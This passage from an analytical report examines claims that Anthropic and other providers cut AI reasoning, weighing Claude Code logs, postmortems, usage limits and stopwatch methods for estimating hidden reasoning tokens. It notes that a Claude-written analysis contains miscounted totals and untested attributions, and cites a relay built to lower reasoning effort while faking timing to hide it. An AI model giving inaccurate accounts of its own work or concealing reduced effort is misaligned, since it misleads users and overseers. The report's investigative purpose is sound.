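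### The postmortem does not explain February

InfoQ judges that the symptoms in the GitHub analysis "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. The dates don't fit. Vanik's logs end on 1 April, so they include only a week of the bug and none of the word limits. The lower default effort covers most of March, but by then reasoning had already fallen by two-thirds. File reads per edit had also dropped early. Here are Vanik's weekly figures, with the changes that took effect each week:

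| Week beginning | File reads per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium default effort |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Idle-session bug |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

This figure is weak evidence about reasoning because it fell from 21.8 to 6.3 before any of these changes. The logs start on 30 January, so the first row covers only a few days, and perhaps a few research-heavy tasks. The figure nearly halved the following week, after adaptive thinking became the default. It then declined slowly and changed little after the cut to medium effort. This timing weakly suggests that the new model or its way of thinking was the main cause of the later decline.

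The change of model also makes the fall in reasoning harder to interpret. Vanik's baseline ends on 8 February, the day before the date Cherny gives for Opus 4.6, so most of it presumably comes from an older model. The newer model may need less reasoning for the same problem. Claude's closing note in the report, written in the voice of Opus 4.6, describes its own decline since the good period, but another model may have done much of the work in that period.

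A shorter thinking block also doesn't necessarily mean less thinking. AWS notes that adaptive thinking automatically lets Claude think between tool calls. A model that used to plan everything in one long block may now reason in several short ones, which lowers the median block length without lowering the total. Older Claude 4 models could also think between tool calls if the programmer turned this on, so the change may have made no difference in Claude Code. The median can also understate a drop in thinking, because a turn with no reasoning, like those Cherny found, leaves no block to measure. Total reasoning per task would avoid both problems, but the report does not give it.

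### How much the workload changed

Vanik was also using Claude Code differently by March. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a compiler project. In early March, Vanik expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects, with agents starting other agents. According to the report, API requests rose eightyfold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March.

That increase is probably exaggerated. The report also counts 5,608 prompts typed by the user in February, and nearly every prompt needs at least one API request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the logs. Assuming at least one request per prompt, the increase was at most about 21-fold. The report mentions gaps in January's data but not in February's. It attributes a factor of 5 to 10 to the larger workload and 10 to 15 to wasted effort by a degraded model, but this split has no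 sound basis if the total is wrong.

The baseline sample is also small, so a handful of sessions could shape the early averages. The report found 72 edits to unread files in the good period and gives this as 6.2% of all edits. That implies a total of about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the two later periods.

Still, the larger workload can't explain everything, because Vanik dates the expansion to early March, and file reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 by mid-February. The workload better explains the later rise in interruptions, since someone supervising ten agents on unfamiliar projects has more to interrupt.

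### Counting after the trouble began

Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude stopping work too soon. It searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?", and told the model to keep working when it found one. The script triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and, according to the report, never before.

But Vanik built the script because of the trouble, adding each phrase after a particular incident, so it could not have caught anything before it existed. Vanik could have made a fairer comparison by running the same phrases over the February logs, although a list drawn from March's failures would still be biased towards March. The counts of self-corrections and file reads are better evidence because they use one method for the whole period.

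The script's total is also unreliable. The report breaks the 173 cases down by type, but the types add up to 149. Its daily counts cover only some of the projects, yet they add up to 176. Claude wrote the report from Vanik's data, and commenters on Hacker News found it odd to trust a model that supposedly couldn't think to analyze its own decline. The errors don't affect the file-read ratios, but they suggest that nobody checked the arithmetic closely. Claude also attributes nearly every pattern, from short variable names to the user's swearing, to shallow thinking, without testing any other cause.

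Token counts would have been a more direct measure than any of these. In the report's totals, output tokens per request fell by about a fifth, from about 650 in February to 525 in March, but the missing February requests make that comparison doubtful. Some of the earlier counts were probably also wrong, because Anthropic noted in its changelog on 8 and 9 April that session logs would now carry final token counts "instead of the streaming placeholder".

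Other outside measurements are inconclusive. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives few details about the method. The article also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, almost the same as the older Opus 4.1 (51%) and Sonnet 4.5 (50%).

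### What Anthropic and its critics still dispute

Anthropic has confirmed the lower default effort, the bug, the word limits and the turns without reasoning. It accepts that the February changes would have affected how much Claude thought. It denies that hiding the text reduced reasoning or that it deliberately degrades its models, and it says it was open with users. Nolan reports that many customers felt the company had initially blamed them for the problems.

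The outcome of Cherny's investigation into skipped reasoning is unknown. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, even though it is Anthropic's only explanation for the February fall in thinking that fits the dates. It is also unclear whether that fall did any harm. The model may have reasoned too little, or it may have needed less reasoning and made careless mistakes for some other reason.

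Vanik rejects Cherny's account altogether. Writing as noxa in the discussion below Cherny's reply, Vanik alleged that Anthropic had silently limited thinking on subscription plans according to load, and had hidden the thinking text so that nobody would notice. The claim about load is a separate issue and rests on time-of-day data. Vanik also wrote that Claude had been thinking at about a tenth of its earlier depth, though the report's own estimates were about a quarter.

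Vanik wrote that this happened with effort set to max and adaptive thinking turned off. If that is right, neither of Cherny's explanations applies to those sessions. But the report does not show when Vanik chose these settings, or separate the sessions that used them from the rest. About 26% of the March requests came from helper agents that Claude had started, and another commenter wrote that users could not control the effort those agents used. Cherny was able to look up the effort level on every request JamesSwift had sent, so Anthropic could do the same for Vanik's sessions, but it has not published such a check.

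## Do providers cut reasoning when demand is high?

Ben Vanik accused Anthropic of reducing Claude's thinking on subscription plans when its servers were busy. Such a load-dependent limit would differ from the lower defaults in ChatGPT and Claude Code, which applied at all hours. Providers have a motive to impose load-dependent limits, mainly on flat-rate plans, but Vanik's logs are poor evidence that Anthropic did so. Providers do admit to capping usage, falling back to smaller models and refusing requests.

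### Who pays for a reasoning token

A provider that sells both subscriptions and API access has a reason to shorten reasoning in its app, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee however long the model thinks, and each reasoning token adds to the provider's costs. API customers pay by the token, including for hidden reasoning, so the provider has, if anything, a reason to lengthen reasoning there.

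The gap is large for heavy users. benvanik values Vanik's usage in March 2026 at $42,121, using assumed token prices for Claude on Amazon's cloud. Vanik paid $400. Reasoning was a small part of the $42,121, since the month's 62.6 million output tokens, which include the reasoning, come to about $4,700 at the assumed $75 per million, or 11% of the total. Most of the rest was for sending long conversations back to the model with every request. Removing all the reasoning would have saved at most 11% directly, and somewhat more because later requests include earlier reasoning, though the logs may have undercounted output. A provider can save more on coding agents by changing how it stores conversations between requests. Anthropic changed its storage on 6 March, VentureBeat (2026) reports.

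A provider might cut reasoning to save money or to cope with peak demand. It would cut reasoning around the clock and buy fewer chips if it wanted lower costs in general, but could limit the cuts to peak times if it were short of chips only then. An extra reasoning token costs the provider little more than electricity at night, when some of the hardware is idle, but at the busiest hour it takes up capacity that another customer's request could have used. Token billing weakens even the peak-time motive, because shortening one customer's reasoning just makes room for another customer who pays the same rate.

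micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) alleges a saving of the first kind. In head-to-head tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol used much less reasoning relative to their opponents than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had. OpenAI may have been cutting costs, or the new models may simply need fewer tokens. Either way, the change came with a new model and not with a busy hour.

Shortages do occur, partly because developers must buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April 2026, according to Nolan. Nolan also reports outages at Anthropic and a memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief called the company's failure to secure enough compute a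 "strategic misstep". The outages are stronger evidence of a shortage than the memo, which comes from a competitor. Other companies are affected too. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them.

### Altman's capacity trade-offs

On 10 August 2025, days after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7% (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power*). He expected much more growth and was raising the limits on how often people could use reasoning. He said OpenAI would soon explain how it planned to make "capacity tradeoffs over the coming months", for example between ChatGPT and the API, existing and new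 users, or research and products.

Those are choices about who gets the hardware, and Altman did not mention reducing the reasoning behind each answer. A month later, though, OpenAI lowered the default thinking time for Plus subscribers. If the reported juice values are proportional to reasoning tokens, the default fell by a factor of 3.6, about enough to offset a 3.4-fold rise in the share of Plus subscribers using reasoning. The match may be a coincidence, since that share doesn't measure how many questions each subscriber asks, and OpenAI gave waiting times as its reason for the change. The new default also applied at all hours, so it was not a load-dependent limit even if a shortage prompted it.

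### Anthropic's denial and the three bugs

Claude users began reporting worse answers in August 2025. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, stated that the company never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. Anthropic's full explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, followed on 17 September. It attributed the worse answers to three bugs and put the denial more strongly: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

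| Bug | What went wrong | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | Servers picked tokens that did not fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | Not published |
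| Token selection error | Software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August–12 September | Not published |

None of these bugs shortened the model's reasoning. They did make answers worse, so the people who complained were right about the decline.

The routing error hurt some people far more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could keep getting bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

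The third bug affected how models running on Google's TPU chips chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability. Parts of Anthropic's software worked with 16-bit numbers and other parts with 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as likeliest, and the software sometimes dropped the likeliest token. Engineers had worked around this problem since December 2024. In late August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes.

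Servers often process requests in larger batches when they are busy, so a bug like this could make answers worse at those times even if no one had decided to limit reasoning. Anthropic does not report that pattern, and the bug may have been unrelated to demand. Still, a solid finding that Claude does worse at busy times would not by itself prove that Anthropic deliberately limits its reasoning. The routing error was also connected to load, since it spread after Anthropic changed how it balanced traffic between servers on 29 August.

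### Why the company's own tests missed the bugs

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It says these failed to catch the bugs for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely moved. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected the increase with that day's routine traffic change.

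The first bug was hard to catch because it affected so few requests. Suppose a test sends 1,000 questions to a model that normally gets 80% right. Chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points (one standard error). A bug that hits 0.8% of requests would affect about eight of those questions. Even if all eight went from right to wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve customers. An outsider looking for a limit that affects a few users for a few hours has the same problem, with fewer test questions.

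### What the denial covers

Anthropic repeated the denial in 2026. On 11 April an employee, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that the company does not "degrade" its models to better serve demand, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic also told Axios that the lower default effort in Claude Code had nothing to do with compute constraints.

These statements don't settle whether shorter reasoning counts as lower quality. In its April postmortem, Anthropic wrote "We never intentionally degrade our models" but also explained that it had deliberately lowered the default effort. It evidently regards effort as a product setting, separate from the model. If so, the denials clearly rule out serving a compressed model when demand is high, but they rule out shortening the reasoning only if Anthropic would consider the resulting answers worse. A promise not to vary the number of reasoning tokens with load would be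 clearer and easier to check.

### Reasoning by hour of day in the Claude Code logs

Vanik's logs are the only detailed data on the question so far. The report uses the same signature-based estimates as before to compare Pacific working hours with evenings and nights.

| Period (2026) | Median thinking, 9am–5pm | Median thinking, 6pm–5am | Off-peak compared with working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–7 March | 553 characters (2,972 blocks) | 607 characters (2,900 blocks) | 9.8% longer |
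| 8 March–1 April | 589 characters (5,492 blocks) | 485 characters (5,282 blocks) | 17.7% shorter |

Reasoning became slightly longer during American office hours and shorter in the evening. Claude, which wrote the report, acknowledges that this runs "counter to the hypothesis" that Anthropic had begun rationing thinking during office hours. It then proposes that demand is highest in the evening, when Americans use the internet at home, but such an explanation is easy to find after seeing which hours had shorter reasoning.

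The hours don't match Anthropic's peak either. When the company offered double usage outside busy periods in March, it defined the busy period as 5am to 11am Pacific time on weekdays (Anthropic, 2026). Only two of the nine "working hours" in the logs fall in that window. In the window's four well-sampled hours, from 7am to 11am, the hourly medians after 8 March range from 441 to 647 characters, compared with 373 to 482 from 5pm to 10pm. The comparison is rough because the logs mix weekdays with weekends, but Claude seems to have thought more in the hours Anthropic called busy.

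"Off-peak" is also a misleading name for the later evening sample. Blocks from 6pm to 10pm make up 73% of it, and none are from 2am to 6am, when American demand is presumably lowest.

#### Thirteen blocks at one in the morning

The report's main argument for rationing is that thinking became more variable across the hours of the day. Before 8 March, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the highest hour as in the lowest. Afterwards the ratio was 8.8, which Claude considers "consistent with a load-sensitive allocation system". But the highest median after 8 March comes from 1am, which has only 13 blocks, perhaps all from one difficult task. The next highest, at 6am, is based on 50 blocks. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6 again.

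Blocks from the same session tend to resemble each other, so even the hours with more blocks contain less information than they would if the blocks were independent. A single long session on a routine job could pull down the median for an evening hour.

Comparing many hours adds to the problem. The later table covers 20 hours of the day, and one of them will be lowest even if all the differences are due to chance. If someone tested each hour against the rest at the usual 5% threshold, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The report includes no such test. It picks out low hours and explains each one, and it wrongly calls 5pm the worst hour when its own table has lower figures for 7pm and 9pm.

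#### The work changed with the clock

Claude decides how long to think according to the task, so the hourly figures depend on what Vanik was doing at each hour. Someone might leave ten agents fixing routine errors at 7pm and plan a difficult feature at 11pm. Something like this may have happened here, since the three hours with the most thinking blocks, 7pm to 10pm, are all among the six hours with the shortest thinking. Perhaps Anthropic's servers were overloaded then, but the logs only record Vanik's own usage. Many agents taking small steps would produce the same pattern even when demand on the servers was low.

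The product and its rules also changed during the period. Anthropic lowered the default effort just before 8 March. The double-usage offer, which ran from 13 to 28 March, gave subscribers a reason to move heavy work out of the morning. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning started on 26 March. American clocks also went forward on 8 March, the day that divides the two periods. If the report kept its times in Pacific Standard Time, as its labels suggest, every time after the change is one hour behind Vanik's local time.

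The earlier period is a poor baseline because most of its blocks must come from the weeks after reasoning had already fallen. The median for the whole period is below 610 characters, while the typical block before 9 February had about 2,200. The table therefore can't support Claude's conclusion that time of day did not matter "when thinking was allocated generously".

This evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic kept reasoning constant, because the data are too noisy to rule out a modest load-dependent limit, or the reverse. To separate the effect of load from that of the work itself, someone would have to send the same problems at every hour for several weeks, with the model and settings fixed.

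### What providers do openly

Anthropic provides the clearest example of limiting usage by time of day. On 26 March 2026 it announced that users on Free, Pro and Max plans would use up their five-hour allowance faster from 5am to 11am Pacific time on weekdays. VentureBeat reports that the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Weekly limits stayed the same, and Team and Enterprise plans were exempt. Restricting individual plans at the busiest hours fits the incentives. In May, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that new capacity had let it drop the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code on Pro and Max.

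A cap of this kind limits how many answers people get without reducing how much the model reasons about each one. Subscribers notice it at once and can complain or leave. A hidden cut in reasoning would let the provider avoid that reaction, at least until someone measured the cut.

Providers can also limit new subscriptions. In April, Anthropic's pricing page showed some visitors a $20 Pro plan without Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called this a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, because usage had "changed fundamentally" since it designed the plans. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI went further in July and suspended new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributes the decision to surging demand and a shortage of computing power.

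#### Smaller models after the limit

OpenAI's main alternative to cutting off users who reach their limit is to switch them to a smaller model. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini was the fallback for subscribers who had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-5.3 Instant Mini as the fallback for the quick, non-reasoning model from 9 April.

This can lower the quality of an answer, but the trigger is one person's usage, not the load on the servers. A heavy user can be switched to the smaller model even when demand is low. Someone whose answers get worse every afternoon may just have used up their allowance by then.

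#### Refusing requests

On 10 February 2026, paying ChatGPT users had trouble getting answers from 8:03 to 9:48 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) traced the failures to one group of servers running GPT-5.2. The group had not regained its full capacity after an earlier reallocation, and morning demand exceeded what was left. OpenAI turned on load shedding (refusing some requests so that the rest can finish), stopped some failed requests from retrying automatically, and added more servers.

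OpenAI's list of emergency measures from that morning doesn't include shortening ChatGPT's reasoning. This is modest evidence that ChatGPT has no automatic way to do so under heavy demand, since that morning would have been the time to use it. But OpenAI could have left such a mechanism out of a public notice, or it could have been running already without saving enough computing capacity. The incident came a week after OpenAI's second cut to Standard thinking time, and the timing may suggest that cost played a part in that cut. However, OpenAI attributes the incident to a failed recovery in one group of servers, not a general shortage.

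Customers who pay by the token also have requests rejected. Šimůnek (2026), in *Rate limited even though we didnt have high traffic*, described 19,000 rejected requests to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Traffic was around 18,000 tokens a minute, against a limit of 3 million. In the error message, Azure cited high demand, said the request exceeded the size "allowed during peak load", and recommended paying for reserved capacity. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which does not reason before answering, so there was no reasoning to shorten.

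### The closest thing to a published load-dependent limit

Microsoft comes closest to admitting that answers get worse when demand is high. Its Copilot Chat gives "priority access" to people with a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and "standard access" to everyone else. Microsoft warns that, with standard access, the quality and performance of some features may vary throughout the day, depending on available capacity. Standard access includes models such as GPT-5, and Microsoft has promised licence holders "more predictable quality and performance" with that model.

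Microsoft does not explain what "quality" means here. Lower quality could mean shorter reasoning, a smaller model, or only lower-resolution images. Office Watch, an independent site about Microsoft's software, lists advanced reasoning among the features that standard access affects, but Microsoft itself does not say this. Microsoft has published the rule, and Copilot tells people when a feature is unavailable, but the company does not promise to tell them when high demand has made an answer worse.

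General searches found no admission, leak or sound measurement of a developer secretly shortening its models' reasoning when demand is high. The searches did not look specifically at Google or xAI, so they are weak evidence about those two companies. In April 2026, VentureBeat described the claims about Anthropic as unproven. The most widely shared benchmark result at the time did not compare busy hours with quiet ones. It showed Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test of whether models make up facts, but the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. The researcher Paul Calcraft calculated a drop of about two points on the tasks common to both runs.

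## What can answer speed reveal?

ChatGPT doesn't show how many reasoning tokens it used, so subscribers who suspect a cut usually time their answers. If an answer that used to take five minutes arrives in two, they conclude that the model is thinking less. They may be right, but reasoning is only one part of latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer:

latency = waiting time + time to read the prompt + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ generation speed

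A model reads the prompt quickly because it processes all of it in parallel, but it has to write its output one token at a time. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing attacks against AI servers, similarly attributes the delay before the first token mostly to queueing and prompt reading, and the gaps between later tokens to the speed of writing.

A model that generates 80 tokens a second takes 150 seconds to produce 12,000 reasoning tokens and 50 seconds to produce 4,000. At 240 tokens a second, it produces 12,000 in 50 seconds. So if the total time drops from 150 seconds to 50, someone who measures only that time can't tell whether the model produced a third as many reasoning tokens or the servers became three times as fast.

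Providers change the speed at which models answer. The 40% speed-up that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.2 in its API would shorten those 150 seconds to 107 without reducing the reasoning. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux saying that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark had become about 30% faster and now ran at over 1,200 tokens a second, which is fast enough to produce 12,000 tokens in ten seconds. Speed can also differ between users. A commenter in davidbarker's discussion quoted roon, an OpenAI employee who got very fast answers on a work account and assumed that the company's internal servers were not running at full load.

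### Why answers slow down

A limit on reasoning normally makes answers faster, so a slow answer more likely comes from busy servers. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same questions to several companies' models every hour for five days in July 2025, and limited each answer to 512 tokens. One model, Llama-3.1-405B on the hosting service Together AI, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to answer. Bian, Yan and colleagues suggest queues for scarce processors or noise in the cloud hardware as causes. In a separate test of OpenAI's priority service, which costs more, GPT-4o's average wait was 5.1 seconds, compared with 9.4 on the ordinary service.

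This variation determines how many timings a test needs. GPT-4o's response times had a standard deviation of 37% of their average. The average of 20 such timings has a standard error of about 8%, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 12%. Twenty timings before a suspected change and 20 after it would therefore reveal a one-third drop in latency, but not a one-tenth drop. The timings must also cover different hours and days, because requests sent close together face the same queue. Reasoning models would need more timings, since the length of their reasoning also varies from run to run.

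Limits on reasoning usually make answers faster, but not always. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning also made the server process more text on each request, so it could have made answers both slower and worse.

### Estimating hidden tokens with a stopwatch

The speed of the visible answer is a clue to how fast the model wrote its reasoning, because the same model normally writes both. This helps separate the model's speed from the amount of reasoning it did. A ChatGPT user can measure the answer's speed by timing it from start to end and counting its tokens with a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. The user can also send a trivial question at about the same time to estimate how much of the wait is unrelated to reasoning.

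If a model takes 53 seconds to start its answer, and 3 seconds to start answering a trivial question, it spent about 50 seconds reasoning. If the answer has 400 tokens and takes 5 seconds to appear, the speed is 80 tokens a second, which at 50 seconds gives about 4,000 reasoning tokens. If the same answer appears in 1.7 seconds, the speed is about 240 tokens a second, and the estimate rises to 12,000.

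Security researchers have tested the link between response time and token count as a way to spy on encrypted conversations. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) first ran models on their own machine, where the correlation between response time and the number of output tokens was at least 0.987. For GPT-4o over the internet, the correlation was only 0.370, so a linear fit would explain about 14% of the variation in response time. The time per token varied more than twofold even without extreme outliers, while network delay varied by only about 30%, so most of the noise came from OpenAI's servers.

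Zhang and colleagues corrected for changes in load by sending extra requests every minute during the attack. They measured the delay before the first token and the time per token, and took the median of five measurements. This raised their success rate by 6 percentage points on one of the five test days, but made little difference when load was steady. An outsider looking for a reasoning limit should likewise measure speed at the time of each test instead of relying on an earlier figure.

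GPT-4o does not reason before it answers, and in these tests it wrote only short explanations. When a model reasons for several minutes, waiting time makes up a smaller share of the total, so it would be a smaller source of error. But if the estimate of generation speed is off by a factor of two, the token estimate is too, however long the model reasons.

#### When the visible answer misleads

Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Predictable text comes out faster because more of the guesses are right. Artificial Analysis, which tracks the speed of AI services, varies its test prompts for this reason, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. A model may write routine code much faster than it reasoned about a hard bug, so using the code's speed to estimate the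 number of reasoning tokens would overestimate it.

The method also fails if the app shows the answer all at once or more slowly than the model writes it. Very short answers are hard to time accurately by hand.

Tools also add to answer time. When a model searches the web, part of the wait is for pages to load. In a test of 30 web research tasks, Bian and colleagues found that fetching and reading a page took a median of about 6 seconds, and that web access accounted for as much as 53.7% of the total time. An assistant that opens 50 pages one after another could spend five minutes fetching and reading them. If the tester leaves search and other tools on, a provider that lowers the number of searches will seem to have cut reasoning.

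Answer speed reveals almost nothing about how many attempts a product runs in parallel. If the product waits for all of them to finish, the answer takes as long as the slowest attempt, so halving their number would make it only slightly faster.

Relays are a further problem because they can fake the timing. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) built a relay that lowered the reasoning effort and added a delay to hide the reduction.

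#### When the trivial question misleads

Models still do some reasoning on a trivial question. In 2025, Nous Research asked models five questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and found that they used hundreds of tokens on average. At 80 tokens a second, 400 tokens add five seconds to what should be a measurement of waiting time. This matters little if the real test takes ten minutes, but it can ruin a comparison of 15-second answers. In a mode that chooses the model automatically, the trivial question may also go to a different model from the hard one.

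Repeating exactly the same question creates another error, because servers often store the results of reading a prompt and can then answer a repeat faster. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this difference in speed to detect such storage at several providers. A tester can avoid the error by starting each prompt with a few new words. This matters most for long documents, which take longer to read.

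### What each kind of limit does to the timings

A set of questions from easy to hard reveals more than one question asked repeatedly. Plotting latency against difficulty should show a rising line, because harder questions usually need more reasoning. The tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's own speed, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. The formula predicts a different pattern for each cause:

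| Cause | Latency as questions get harder | Trivial questions | Speed of the visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap | Rises, then stops at a ceiling | Same | Same |
| Lower effort | Rises less steeply | About the same | Same |
| Some requests sent to a smaller model | Two clusters at the same difficulty | May also form two clusters | Two different speeds |
| Model skips reasoning on some requests | Some hard questions get almost instant answers | About the same | Same |
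| Faster generation | Rises less steeply | Slightly faster | Faster |
| Longer queue | The whole line moves up | Slower by the same amount | Same |

Lower effort and faster generation have almost the same effect on the line. Halving the number of reasoning tokens shortens the reasoning time exactly as much as doubling the generation speed, so asking more hard questions can't distinguish the two. The only way to distinguish them is to measure how fast the model generates the visible answer.

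A cap leaves the most distinctive pattern. With a cap of 8,192 reasoning tokens, the default on Google Cloud for models older than Gemini 3, a model running at 80 tokens a second would reason for at most 102 seconds. Hard questions would cluster near that time limit, while easy ones would take as long as before. But if the speed varied between 60 and 120 tokens a second, the limit would move between 137 and 68 seconds and might be hard to see. The tester should therefore convert each reasoning time to an estimated number of tokens, using the speed at that moment, before plotting it.

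A cap on thinking time would reduce how much a model can reason when its servers are busy. The evidence for such a cap is one user's remark, in the forum discussion *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, that difficult mathematics questions often hit a 15-minute thinking limit in ChatGPT. Under that limit, a model generating 50 tokens a second could write 45,000 tokens, but only 22,500 if heavy load slowed it to 25 tokens a second. The hardest questions would then get half the reasoning, with no change in latency or the effort setting. The limit on reasoning would depend on load even if the provider had never planned that.

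Two clusters of response times are a weaker clue than a ceiling. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* that switching between models can split response times into two or more groups. They measured ten relays but treated latency only as a supporting signal, because server load and network conditions also affect it. Adaptive thinking can also produce two clusters, when a model reasons on some questions but not others. The writing speed of the visible answers helps distinguish model switching from adaptive thinking, because a smaller model usually writes faster, whereas reasoning first doesn't change how fast a model writes its answer.

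Lin and colleagues' timings are doubtful. On mathematics questions, the slowest GPT-4o answer took between 45.5 and 45.8 times as long as the fastest on OpenAI's service and on each of the ten relays. Eleven independent sets of measurements would almost never agree so closely. The reported ranges look like multiples of one another, so they are poor evidence of how the relays differ.

### What speed trackers can and can't detect

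Outsiders could check complaints against public records of past speeds. Artificial Analysis tests models through their APIs every six hours and publishes the average over five days. In each run, it sends the same prompts to every service. It also repeats the tests from separate, ordinary-looking accounts to check that providers aren't giving it special treatment.

Artificial Analysis's older latency figures are little help in finding a reasoning limit. Until 3 November 2026, the company used a model's speed and average number of reasoning tokens to estimate the wait for an answer. If a provider reduced reasoning, the estimate would not change until someone counted the tokens again. The company now times each request, so its figures should change if a provider cuts reasoning. However, the prompts change from run to run, and a five-day average can hide a limit that applies for only a few hours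 a day. The figures cover only APIs, so they are of little use for judging ChatGPT.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company calculates "Time per Task" by dividing the number of tokens a model used in its intelligence tests by the model's current speed. A model can therefore appear to finish tasks faster after a speed-up even though nobody has timed it doing them.

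The November update also changed "output speed" to cover the whole request, including the wait for the first token. If a model waits 5 seconds and then writes 1,000 tokens in 10 seconds, the old method gives 100 tokens a second and the new one gives 67. A chart that combined old and new figures would show a slowdown that never happened. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, measures speed from the first token, so its figures aren't comparable with the new ones.

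### ChatGPT at four tokens a second

In late January 2026, a Plus subscriber reported in *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation* that ChatGPT had taken 60 seconds to write 219 visible tokens, about 4 a second. The thinking before the answer had not seemed unusually slow. Another participant received 1,562 tokens in about 28 seconds, or roughly 55 a second.

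Other users in the discussion found that Thinking answers were slow while Instant answers stayed fast. Clearing their caches and trying several devices didn't help, which is evidence against one suggested cause, a browser problem that slowed the display. A business customer in Germany had slow answers in normal chats but not in temporary ones, and Codex also worked. This suggests a problem on OpenAI's side that affected certain modes and accounts, rather than a general shortage of capacity. The original poster saw the problem from about 28 January to 3 February, though others still had it later.

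It also shows how the stopwatch method can fail. One user waited 20 seconds for the thinking and another 140 for an answer of 719 tokens, or about 5 tokens a second. At that speed, the model would have produced only about 100 reasoning tokens in 20 seconds. If it had reasoned at 50 tokens a second and only the visible text was slow, it would have produced about 1,000. Slow visible text fits better with thinking times that seemed normal, but nobody had recorded earlier thinking times to compare. To rule out a slow display, the users also needed to check when the text reached their computers, which a browser's developer tools can show.

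OpenAI's accidental cut to Extended thinking was in effect throughout that week, so people were complaining that Extended was too slow while it was reasoning less than intended. Anyone who looked only at total latency would have missed the cut.

### Heavy thinking in half the time

A user in the same discussion reported that Heavy thinking time had fallen from 30 minutes to 10–15. This drop probably had little to do with the speed-up from 4 to 14 tokens a second, because the original poster measured that speed-up on a Plus plan, which didn't include Heavy, and timed only visible text.

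Timing the visible answers on Heavy before and after the change would have helped. A model writing 50 tokens a second without a break produces 90,000 tokens in 30 minutes. Writing that many in 10 to 15 minutes would take 100 to 150 tokens a second, and the visible answer should speed up too. If the answer still ran at 50, the model was probably reasoning less or using fewer tools. The user suspected a lower limit on tool calls, so the test should also have included tasks that needed no tools. It should have used the same prompts each time, rather than the "similar types of tasks" the user compared.

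Nobody can go back and make these measurements, since OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and the missing document

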